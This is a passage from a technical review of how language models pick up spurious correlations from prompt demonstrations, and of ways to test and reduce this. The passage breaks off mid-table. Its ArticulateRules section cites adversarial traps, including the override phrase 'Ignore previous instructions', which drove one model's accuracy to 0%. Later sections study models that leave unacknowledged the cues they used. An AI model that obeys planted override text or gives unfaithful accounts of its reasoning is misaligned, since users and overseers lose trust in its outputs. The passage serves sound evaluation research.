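A language model can write texts for all four cells with little effort, as the Claude models did for the ranking of 37 features. The effort then goes into checking the texts, which may miss the intended label or differ between the cells in unintended ways.

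*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), which generates looser rewrites than crowd workers' minimal edits, includes examples of both problems. One version of the method turned a mildly positive review about a sad ending into "A film about the end of the world as we know it", which has no clear sentiment. Another version made the same review negative by adding "but it's not a great one", which raised its length from 14 words to 20. It also made a second review negative by adding a clause at the end. If most of its rewrites worked like this, negative texts would be systematically longer, and a user who wanted to remove a correlation with length would have created a new one.

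### Decorrelating the demonstrations or the test set

The user can apply these methods to the demonstrations in the prompt, to the texts the model has to label, or to both. The results have different meanings:

| Demonstrations | Test texts | What the model's accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Correlated | How well it does on more texts of the same kind, whichever rule it uses |
| Correlated | Decorrelated | Which rule it follows after this prompt |
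| Decorrelated | Correlated | How well it does on texts of the same kind after a better prompt, but not by which rule |
| Decorrelated | Decorrelated | Whether it can do the intended task when the prompt doesn't support the shortcut |

Si and colleagues used correlated demonstrations and tested only on conflict examples, so their measure could show a preference. To measure how much harm a correlation in the prompt does, an experimenter has to run a correlated prompt and a balanced one on the same decorrelated test set. If the gap between agreeing and conflict examples is 25 points with the correlated prompt and 5 with the balanced one, the correlation in the prompt accounts for 20 points, and the other 5 must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the model's training.

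A balanced prompt of 16 demonstrations has four from each cell, so eight contradict the length rule. A random draw of 16 from the 200 reviews would contain about three that do. With only 16 texts, many other features will still correlate with the label by chance, so the experimenter should draw several balanced sets and average the results.

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a set of talk slides, reports an early use of the gap between agreeing and conflict examples for in-context learning. The experiments planted features such as punctuation marks and short phrases in SST-2 reviews. GPT-3 models showed a gap when the planted feature predicted the label perfectly. The gap shrank when the labels were words instead of digits and when the correlation was weaker. It also shrank when the prompt had 32 demonstrations instead of 8, the opposite of what Schoch and Ji found for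 length.

A balanced test set doesn't predict how well a model will do in use, because real texts are rarely balanced. If a share $c$ of the user's texts are conflict examples, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-c) \times \text{accuracy on agreeing examples} + c \times \text{accuracy on conflict examples}.$$

The mixture of the two rules would score 80% on a source like the original, where $c$ is 0.2, and 65% on a source where most positive reviews are short and $c$ is 0.8. The sentiment rule would score 80% on both.

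### Repairs that create another correlation

Label-flipping edits are meant to remove spurious correlations without anyone having to list the spurious features first. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that this works only partly.

They studied inference pairs from SNLI that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited. Among pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the correct answer was entailment in 66% of the original pairs and 77% of the edited data, according to He's slides. The shortcut "high overlap means entailment" had therefore become more reliable. Negation had also become a more reliable sign of contradiction. Among pairs with a word like "not" in the hypothesis, contradictions made up 52% of the original pairs and 66% of the edited ones.

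Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so a worker who follows the instructions can still strengthen the correlation between negation and contradiction. Models also learned this correlation. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on the original pairs and 55.7% after training on the edited ones. A user who edits reviews to balance length should therefore remeasure every feature on the list afterwards.

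Edits can also hide features that the model should use. He's slides give an example in which "The book is good" is edited to "The book is not good", and "The movie is boring" to "The movie is fascinating". A classifier that gives each word a weight learns from the original sentences that "book" and "good" are positive and that "movie" and "boring" are negative. Training on the edits too reduces the weights of "book" and "movie" to zero, as it should. But the weight of "good" also falls to zero, because the word now occurs once under each label.

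Joshi and He prove that in a simple linear model, editing only some of the informative features can be worse than editing none. In their model, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the squared strength of all the informative ones. They also trained the language model RoBERTa on pairs edited only by inserting words. It then got 79.3% of new insertions right, but only 55.0% of edits that changed a negation. After training on the same amount of unedited data, it got 69.3% of the negation edits right. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the training edits became more varied, although the number of examples stayed the same.

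Edited data also seem to be most useful in small amounts. When models were trained on SNLI pairs and tested on MultiNLI, edited data helped only below about 2,000 examples, and beyond that unedited data did better. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples improve a model no more than a similar number of unedited ones, and can make it less robust on difficult test sets. A prompt contains far fewer than 2,000 examples, which might favour edited demonstrations. But all these experiments changed the model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts.

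#### Conflict examples from another source

Test sets can have the same kind of flaw. The table shows two ways to test a model trained on MultiNLI for the word-overlap shortcut. One uses HANS, and the other uses suitable pairs from MultiNLI itself. He's slides give these accuracies:

| Model | HANS: entailed | HANS: not entailed | MultiNLI: entailed | MultiNLI: not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
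| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

The gap for BERT-base is 86 points on HANS and 14 on MultiNLI. The non-entailed HANS pairs contain constructions that are rare in the training data, so a model can fail on them either because it relies on overlap or because it can't handle the construction. With RoBERTa-large, the two tests would lead to opposite conclusions about whether there is much of a problem. Conflict examples should therefore come from the same source as the agreeing ones wherever possible, even if they are harder to find there.

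### Can balancing ever be complete?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that the whole approach has a limit. Their target is the proposal in *Competency Problems* that no single word should carry information about the label. They give four training texts that meet this condition:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
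| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once under each label, but a model can still get every label right by memorising pairs of words, without learning what the words mean. It would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words across the labels as well, and then longer phrases.

But if a dataset balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, no text in it predicts its own label, and a model has nothing to learn. For example, the hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment is whether exactly one of two digits is 1. If the label depends on this feature, only the two digits together predict it, and a dataset that balances pairs would have to include every pair with both labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing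 could remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

They also doubt that such a point would be desirable. When a text leaves something out, people assume what is likely, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less. They add that filtering hasn't kept up with progress in models. HellaSWAG is a test of common sense whose makers removed the questions that existing models could easily answer, yet the best score on it rose from 47% to 93% within about two years.

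This is a strong argument against hoping for a dataset without any shortcuts, but a weaker one against the procedure in this section. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some correlations and can improve generalisation. A test for a length rule only needs to balance length and the features that correlate with it. On the 80 balanced reviews, the length rule scores 50% whatever other correlations remain. A high score therefore rules out the length rule, but it doesn't prove that the model judges sentiment, since the model might use a shortcut that isn't on the list.

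Part of the argument about pairs of words doesn't hold under Eisenstein's criterion. Replacing "not good" with "very good" should change the label, so that pair doesn't need balancing. The worry about lost knowledge also applies mainly to training data, since a model loses no knowledge when it is tested on a balanced set, and balanced demonstrations don't change its weights.

Slides by He instead distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. A film's title is irrelevant, for example, while the word "not" is necessary. Balancing works for irrelevant features but can fail for necessary ones, even when it removes the correlation completely. In one experiment, RoBERTa-large was trained on MultiNLI pairs in which word overlap no longer predicted the label, but its accuracy still differed between pairs with high and low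 overlap. This is probably because a model has to reason differently about the two kinds of pair, and balancing the labels doesn't teach it how. Balancing should therefore work for the length of film reviews, which is irrelevant to their label, but may fail for negation, which a user might also want to balance.

Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend learning from a few examples or none instead of training on ever larger balanced datasets. This removes the large training set in which weak correlations accumulate, but the experiments with triggers and text length show that a short prompt can have the same problem.

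### Tests that change the inputs or remove their meaning

All the methods so far start from a list of suspected correlations. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) avoids the need for a list by drawing the test texts from a different distribution than the demonstrations. Any regularity specific to the demonstrations then stops being useful, even if no one has identified it.

The study has nine tasks with exact rules, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros, or whether a path leads through a maze. Small programs generate the inputs with known probabilities, so the distance between the demonstrations and the test inputs can increase in fixed steps, from 0 to 0.85. Because the inputs are strings of symbols, a model can't rely on what it knows about films or restaurants. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5, all from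 2023 or 2024, and they received up to 100 demonstrations.

Accuracy rose with more demonstrations and was usually highest with 50 to 100. It fell as the test inputs became less similar to the demonstrations. The decline was steepest for chain-of-thought prompts, in which the demonstrations include written reasoning. Their average fitted slope was −1.4, compared with −0.4 for prompts with demonstrations and no instructions. The slope varied widely between tasks, and its standard deviation for chain of thought (1.9) was larger than the magnitude of the average.

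To see how much the instructions contribute, de Wynter also replaced them with random words. Dickson (2025), in *LLM in-context learning (ICL) is learning, but not how you think*, quotes one such line, "Every zumpus is a shumpus." With few demonstrations the models did very badly, sometimes getting nothing right, but with many they were almost as accurate as with real instructions.

de Wynter concludes that in-context learning focuses too much on spurious features of the demonstrations. The decline with distance fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. In some tasks the shift also makes the problem harder, for example because the maze changes size, and a model with the right rule could fail for that reason. The design can show that something in the demonstrations didn't carry over, whereas a balanced test set can show whether it was length. The two kinds of test complement each other,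 but de Wynter's study covers neither ordinary texts such as reviews nor reasoning models. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better on these tasks but to remain sensitive to such shifts.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, keep ordinary sentences but give them labels that no person would choose. They run each sentence through the model and record its internal activity in one layer as a vector $h$. They then pick a direction $w$ and label the sentence by the side on which it falls:

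$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model gets the sentences with these labels as demonstrations and has to label a new one. Most of the directions are principal components, the directions along which the sentences vary most, second most, and so on. Positions along different principal components are linearly uncorrelated by construction, so the experimenter can base a task on the eighth component without discarding or editing sentences to decorrelate it from the first seven.

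Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 27B from 2026, learned labels based on the first, second, fourth and eighth components fairly well. They learned little from labels based on the 32nd component or later ones, even with hundreds of demonstrations. This resembles the result for linear probes, which rely on whichever of two features changes a model's activations more. But each task here has only one rule that fits the labels, so the study measures which rules a model can learn, not which it would use if two fit.

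The models' answers were closest to those of a learner that averages the demonstrations for each label and gives a new sentence the label of the nearer average. Such a learner cannot ignore irrelevant features, so if the positive demonstrations happen to be long, their average reflects length as well as sentiment.

Xiong and colleagues are right to say that their labels reduce, rather than eliminate, the influence of familiar meanings. A principal component may well correlate with topic, sentiment or length, and a model that learns it could be using any of these. To find out which, an experimenter would have to measure how each feature is associated with the new labels and then balance the sentences, as with the 200 reviews.

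## Asking the model which rule it used

Balancing a dataset takes time, so a user might prefer to ask the model which rule it followed. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested how well models answer that question on tasks where the researchers knew the rule. They finished most of the work by June 2023, and the newest model in the main comparison is GPT-4.

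### Tasks with a known rule

Their dataset, ArticulateRules, contains few-shot tasks that a program generates from 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word W", "ends with the word W" or "contains a digit". Most texts are five unrelated words or digits, and the label is True or False. The prompt tells the model that the pattern is simple and that a plain English sentence can explain it. In one task the rule is "contains the word 'card'", and the examples include these:

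| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| stick iron card differ foot | True |
| job play indicate fair few | False |
| cardinal unit many allow stand | False |
| simple famous carte run truck | False |
| The input contains the word "card". | False |
| felt card continent | True (for the model to predict) |

The fifth text does contain "card". Its label is False, presumably because the program splits texts at spaces, so a word with quotation marks and a full stop attached counts as a different word.

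Several of these texts are designed to mislead the model. The dataset has 15 kinds, which Sherburn and colleagues call adversarial attacks, including synonyms, translations, misspellings, capital letters, spaces inside a word, and instructions to give a particular label. In the in-context version, half of the demonstrations are adversarial attacks.

### Why the researchers test the labels first

To grade a model's stated rule, we need to know which rule the model follows. Suppose it answers True whenever the letters "card" appear, even inside "cardinal". If it states its rule as "contains the word 'card'", it has described the task correctly but not its own behavior. The two rules almost always give the same answer on ordinary texts, so accuracy on texts like the demonstrations (in-distribution accuracy) doesn't show which one the model follows. Sherburn and colleagues therefore also measure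 accuracy on kinds of traps that are absent from the demonstrations (out-of-distribution accuracy), which serve as conflict examples for many near-miss rules at once.

A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on ordinary texts labelled every ordinary test text correctly for rules of the form "contains the word W". On texts containing a trap, its accuracy fell to 55% when the trap was a space inside a word, 45% when it was formatting marks such as asterisks, and 0% when it was an instruction like "Ignore previous instructions." A researcher who had looked only at the ordinary texts would have wrongly concluded that the model followed the rule.

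Even a perfect score on the traps wouldn't prove that a model uses the intended rule. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model that seems to check for "lizard" might actually check for either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a made-up word that appears in no test. They accept a close match, with around 90% accuracy on unfamiliar traps.

### How they score the stated rules

In the multiple-choice test, the model sees the labelled examples and two candidate rules, only one of which fits them all, so guessing scores 50%. In the free-form test, the model writes the rule in its own words and gets credit if its sentence means the same as the true rule. People graded some of these answers, and GPT-4 graded others after matching human judgement on about 95% of 78 answers.

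A model also gets credit for stating an unexpected rule if that rule describes its labels on a wide range of texts. Sherburn and colleagues read hundreds of answers and found no such rule. Each answer was either the intended rule or one that contradicted the examples.

### The gap between following a rule and stating it

The table shows each model's average accuracy, in percent, over the three kinds of rule on which it classified ordinary texts best. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3.

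| Model | Labels, familiar kinds of text | Labels, unfamiliar traps | Stated rule, multiple choice | Stated rule, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 71.9 |

On unfamiliar traps, GPT-3 labeled about 90% of cases correctly but could state the rule only 7% of the time, a gap of about 82 points. For GPT-4 the gap is 21 points. These gaps exaggerate the difference, because guessing gets half of the labels right but practically none of the free-form rules. On multiple-choice questions about the rule, which have the same 50% baseline as classification, GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-4 always chose the right rule, but it failed to state the rule in its own words in more than a quarter of cases.

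The results cover only each model's three best kinds of rule, which favours the models. Those kinds can differ from model to model, so comparisons between models are less exact.

Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on ten kinds of rule until more than 90% of its labels were correct, both on ordinary texts and on texts designed to mislead it. Even after this practice, none of its free-form answers correctly stated the rule. In multiple choice it averaged 54%, with large differences between rules. For the rule "does not start with the word W", it chose the right option only 8% of the time, so it was systematically picking the wrong one.

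They then trained the model on correct explanations of all but one rule and tested it on the one they had left out. The multiple-choice average rose to 79%, but the free-form average reached only 6%, and seven of the ten rules stayed at zero. The model's explanations often included the right word but gave the wrong rule for it. For "contains the word 'broke'", for example, it answered that "broke" is in position 4 and not capitalised.

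They suggest, without testing it, that fine-tuning may have added little more than a linear classifier on the model's last activations, which the model could not describe. Such a classifier would resemble the linear probes in the experiments on feature strength. If this is right, the result is weaker evidence about learning from a prompt, where the model still has access to the examples when someone asks for the rule.

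### Checking a stated rule on conflict examples

A model's stated rule is faithful if it describes what actually produced the model's labels. But a model can also reread the demonstrations, work out a plausible rule and state that one, which is a problem for anyone who suspects a shortcut. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish the two cases, and conclude that a high score is necessary for faithful explanation but not sufficient.

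This matters less in ArticulateRules, because its examples are meant to fit only one simple rule. In a prompt where length and sentiment both fit, rereading the examples would probably lead the model to answer "positive reviews get 1", whichever feature had influenced its labels. The stated rule is therefore a hypothesis, which the user can test on conflict examples, selected or written as for any decorrelated test set.

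Suppose a model has seen 16 reviews in which length matches sentiment, and states that it labels by sentiment. The user runs the same prompt on 80 new reviews and gets these (invented) results:

| | Answers that match sentiment | Answers that match length |
|---|---|---|
| 40 agreeing examples | 38 | 38 |
| 40 conflict examples | 26 | 14 |

If the model used only sentiment, the stated rule should match its answers about equally often in both rows. It matches 95% in the first and 65% in the second. This 30-point difference is more than three times its standard error of 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model mixes the two rules, it labels about 30% of the reviews by length. In that case, the stated rule is true of most reviews but omits the model's use of length, which the user needed to know about.

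The same model would look honest on ordinary texts. On the review website where length matches sentiment 90% of the time, its answers would match the stated rule in

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 65\% = 92\%$$

of cases, barely more than the 90% for a model that uses nothing but length. High agreement between a model's answers and its stated rule is therefore weak evidence unless the test includes plenty of conflict examples.

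### Stated rules and labels in the same answer

Nobody appears to have published ArticulateRules results for models from 2025 or 2026, but several newer studies address related questions. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) again tested GPT-4. The model received sets of labelled objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", stated the rule it had inferred and then labelled a new set. The researchers turned each stated rule into code and checked whether the code gave the same labels as the model.

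For 34 rules that combine features with "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 did so for 96.3% of the objects. By the end, it also labelled 93.4% of objects correctly, but its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. For instance, when the true rule was "circle and blue", it stated "large and blue", which fit 85% of the labels it had been shown. Size was irrelevant, and a user who read the stated rule would have caught the mistake.

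The 96.3% agreement is more informative than it would be for reviews from the website, because the objects combine size, colour and shape at random. However, GPT-4 wrote its rule before the labels, so it could have applied the rule it had just written. Asking for the rule also seems to have changed its behaviour. When it only had to label objects, its accuracy at the end was 98.7%. Collecting labels without asking for a rule in the same answer would therefore better show how a model normally labels reviews.

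Asking for the rule after the label has the opposite problem, because the label can influence the stated rule. A student draft, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), reports preliminary results for a small Llama 3.1 model that labelled an object and then stated its rule. When the experimenters swapped the label before the model stated the rule, the rule changed about 90% of the time. This looks like after-the-fact justification, but it could also be reasonable, since the swapped label adds another labelled example to the context. The rule also changed about 80% of the time when the model was given a different object to label, which is harder to defend as reasonable. The draft covers only a few rules, and small models did badly when they had to label and explain together.

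### Reasoning models

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations of one coloured grid changing into another, and the model must state the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, each grid is a table of numbers that stand for colours. With medium reasoning effort and no extra tools, o3 solved 77% of the text puzzles, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People who saw the puzzles as images solved 73%.

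The researchers graded the stated rules by hand and counted a rule as "correct-unintended" if it fit the demonstrations but missed the intended idea. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number representing their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fit every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude's unintended rule happened to give the right answer, so checking only the answer would not have revealed it. The models stated intended rules considerably less often than people did.

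These models therefore reported shortcuts at least some of the time. In the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the answer matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time. But each puzzle has only one new grid, and several rules can give the same answer on it. For this reason, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses ten new grids per puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model tested, solved 63% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures may be mistakes in drawing a grid. The study didn't collect stated rules, but it shows that one correct answer is weak evidence of which rule a model used.

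A planted cue gives a more direct test, because the researchers know what the model should mention. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) includes prompts in which a black square marks the correct answer in every demonstration. Reasoning models acknowledged cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training. This held across cue types and after correcting for false positives.

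*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts a model as acknowledging a cue only if it names the cue as a reason for its answer. By that standard, a model that mentions a review's length but justifies its answer by the sentiment has not acknowledged using length.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which leaves out a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no explanation can list everything. One remedy would be to sample the reasoning several times and check whether the cue ever comes up. When the cue was a professor's suggested answer, taking 16 samples brought Gemma 3 4B's rate of mentioning it close to 90%, while two other models stayed below 50%. When the cue was a black square, extra samples made little difference for any model. The paper suggests that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging. Review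 length isn't a recommendation, so it is probably more like the black square, and a user can't rely on asking repeatedly to reveal it.

A model's written reasoning about a film review may have little to do with the label it gives. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 recent models on SST-2 and other tasks. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning depended more on their steps. The study didn't plant a shortcut or ask models which rule they used, but if a model can label a review without its stated reasons, those reasons can't show that it ignored the review's length.

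## Training models to ignore spurious features in the prompt

A developer who can't rely on a model's explanation of the rule it uses might try to train a model that ignores spurious features. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) tried this in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Instead of prompting a general language model, they trained a small transformer with 80 million parameters from scratch, only to label a new item after reading a sequence of labelled ones.

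Most of their items are pictures. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the spurious feature is the background. Most landbirds in the training set appear on land, and most waterbirds on water. Bird type and background together give four groups. The two minority groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) are the conflict examples, and the smaller of them has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. An existing image model, DINOv2, turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and the transformer receives that instead of the picture.

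### How the ordinary method fails

The ordinary way to train such a learner is to draw labelled pictures from the training set, put them in a row, and have the transformer predict each label from the picture and everything before it. Harutyunyan and colleagues did this with 2 million sequences of 512 examples, in which 10% of each class were conflict examples. It went wrong in two ways:

- The transformer stored the task in its weights. A waterbird has the same label in every sequence, so the transformer could learn to recognise waterbirds and ignore the examples. On the group it found hardest, it was right 87.0% of the time after 4 examples and 84.8% after 512.
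- It also learned to use the background. The picture it has to label comes from the same skewed source as the examples, so the background gives the right answer 90% of the time, and training rewards the transformer for using it.

### Building better training sequences

The remedy changes the training sequences in three steps:

1. Shuffle the embeddings. For each sequence, the researchers choose a new random order for the 768 numbers and apply it to every picture in that sequence. A number that helps identify waterbirds is then in a different place each time, so a memorised rule stops working and the transformer has to use the examples.
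2. Balance the queries. The labelled examples keep their correlation with the background, but the picture to be labelled (the query) is equally likely to come from any of the four groups. The background now gives the right answer only half of the time, so training no longer rewards its use.
3. Put a query after every example. With a single query at the end, the transformer gets only one balanced prediction to learn from in each sequence, which makes training slow. Having it predict the labels of the examples as well would reward use of the background again. The researchers therefore insert a balanced query after each example and prevent the rest of the sequence from attending to it. A single pass then gives 512 predictions, one for each context length from 1 to 512.

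The second step has the same drawback as balancing a dataset by hand, because someone has to know the spurious feature and record it for every training picture.

### Worst-group accuracy and the methods for comparison

Because average accuracy can hide a shortcut, the study reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y],$$

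where $D_g$ is the set of test pictures in group $g$. A classifier that looks only at the background scores zero.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compare their learner with methods that train a new classifier on the examples in each context. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which makes the average loss as small as possible. (The loss $\ell_i$ is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right label of example $i$.) GroupDRO, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

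$$\text{ERM: } \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{GroupDRO: } \min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.1 on 90 agreeing examples and 2 on 10 conflict examples, and another has a loss of 0.4 on all of them. ERM selects the first because its average loss is only 0.29. GroupDRO selects the second because its worst group has a loss of 0.4 instead of 2. GroupDRO needs a group label for every example, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that it can overfit if one group has many wrong labels. But in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), GroupDRO correctly classified 83% of the minority-group pictures in Waterbirds, compared with 60% for ERM.

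The third comparison is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a query the label of the example it most resembles.

### Results with 512 examples

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequences | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 | 84.1 |
| Ordinary sequences, shuffled embeddings | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 | 87.5 |
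| Balanced queries | 86.9 | 82.1 | 27.5 | 86.9 |
| Balanced queries, shuffled embeddings | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4 | 71.2 | 37.8 | 86.5 |
| ERM | 88.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 | 87.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 86.9 | 61.5 | 87.2 |

On the original Waterbirds, shuffling alone was enough, and adding balanced queries did not help. A linear classifier can recover the type of bird from the DINOv2 embeddings about 95% of the time, but the background only about 65%. The researchers therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, in which the background is perfectly recoverable. They added a fixed vector to the embeddings of images with one background and subtracted it from those with the other. On this version, balanced queries raised accuracy from 77.5% to 90.2%.

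The largest gain was on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces and blond men are rare. Without both changes to the sequences, the transformer classified only about a quarter of its worst group correctly.

The evidence for this kind of training comes almost entirely from image datasets. MultiNLI is the only text dataset, and its results are much weaker. The task is to recognise contradictions, and the spurious feature is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The full method beat ERM by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Shuffling also didn't do much to stop the transformer from storing the task, since it already scored 85.8% with two examples.

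With a shorter context of 16 examples from Waterbirds-severe, ERM scored 1.9% and GroupDRO 2.8%, but the transformer with the full method scored 75.9%. Conflict examples make up 10% of the data, so a context this short has fewer than two on average, and the near-zero scores of ERM and GroupDRO suggest that many had none. Without conflict examples, a context can't show whether the label depends on the bird or the background, so the transformer must have learned during training a strong prior favoring the bird over the background.

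### Does the learner work on other tasks?

A general ability to detect spurious features is much more useful than a prior against one particular background, so Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the Waterbirds learner on tasks it had not seen. On tasks without a spurious feature, it distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 examples, and pairs of amphibian and mammal categories with 98.5% accuracy after 512. When the researchers swapped the two labels in Waterbirds, its overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points, so it had learned to infer the meaning of the labels from the examples.

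The learner trained on the original Waterbirds failed when it met new spurious features. On Waterbirds-severe, it got every majority-group picture right and every minority-group picture wrong. It also did badly when the task was to name the background, with an overall accuracy of 54.4%. Even when the examples were balanced so that only the background predicted the label, it reached just 58.5%. Information about the background also faded from one layer of the transformer to the next. The model seems to have learned to discard this background whatever the examples showed. A text model trained this way to ignore length would be no use for flagging long reviews.

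#### Training on many tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues then trained a learner on 4 million sequences from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Each sequence used two categories picked at random from 191 and had its own artificial spurious feature. To create the feature, the researchers chose up to 199 positions in the embedding and, in 10% of the examples from each category, replaced the numbers there with numbers from the other category. The numbers at these positions therefore usually matched the example's label but sometimes matched the other category. Half of the queries also had replaced numbers. Nobody had to annotate the examples, because the program tracked which ones it had changed.

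Two additions helped a little. The researchers marked each example with its group as well as its label. They also replaced a quarter of the queries with copies of earlier examples, which the transformer can answer correctly by finding the earlier example and repeating its label. This encourages it to form induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

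The resulting learner scored 99.1% on minority-group queries from categories it had never seen, only slightly above GroupDRO (99.0%) and ERM (98.4%). The Waterbirds result is more informative. With 256 examples, the learner reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, about the same as the learner trained on Waterbirds itself and higher than GroupDRO's 89.8%. Training on varied tasks therefore produced a learner that could handle a real spurious feature that was not in its training data.

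But the learner scored 2.3% on Waterbirds-severe, while GroupDRO scored 78.6%. When the researchers varied the length of the added background vector, the learner performed well until the vector reached about 40% of the average embedding length. It may have learned to handle the overwritten numbers and features of similar strength, but not a feature that changes the whole embedding. The researchers acknowledge that they trained it on only one type of spurious feature.

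#### A model for tables

TabPFN, a leading model for data in tables, also learns in context after training on many artificial tasks. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it follows spurious signals. The paper's artificial data imitate a hospital where a measurement combines a patient's true health with equipment error. An unrecorded factor, such as the patient's background, affects both the error and recovery. The researchers measured how much the prediction changed when they swapped the equipment error, and divided this by the change when they swapped the health signal.

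Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear learner, this ratio is proportional to $\rho_S/\rho_C$, where $\rho_S$ is the covariance of the equipment error with recovery and $\rho_C$ is that of the health signal. TabPFN's ratios closely followed this pattern (correlation 0.979). Larger contexts didn't fix the problem, and where the spurious signal was strong they increased the ratio by up to 1.74 times. This is because the error carries information about the unrecorded factor, so it does help to predict recovery at that hospital. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird alone determines the label, so more conflict examples can expose the shortcut. Vlontzos and colleagues still reduced TabPFN's reliance on the error by 98.8%, without retraining it, by adding context examples in which they had swapped the spurious part.

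### Removing neurons that copy answers

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2026, first released in 2024), Ali, Wolf and Titov try to reduce copying errors by repairing an existing language model. A model makes a copying error when it gives a wrong answer that appears in one of the demonstrations. For example, if the prompt gives the number of vowels in "Dolphin" as 2 and in "Beautiful" as 5, and then asks about "Octopus", the right answer is 3, and an answer of 2 or 5 is a copying error.

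These errors are too common to be coincidences. The vowel counts ranged from 1 to 8, so if wrong answers were spread evenly, about 14% would match a single demonstration. In eight of the nine models tested, between 75% and 99% of wrong answers matched it.

To find the neurons responsible for copying, Ali and colleagues used 300 vowel-counting prompts with two demonstrations each. They raised the weights of each neuron in a layer from zero to their normal values in 20 steps and added up the effect on the gap between the probability of a copied answer and that of the right one. The total is the neuron's score, which is in effect how much the neuron widens the gap. They then pruned the highest-scoring neurons by setting their weights to zero. They used another 100 vowel-counting prompts to choose which layer to prune and how much of it, from 1% to 10%. The method therefore needs no data from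 the task the user cares about.

The gains were largest in small models with very few demonstrations:

| Model and task | Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
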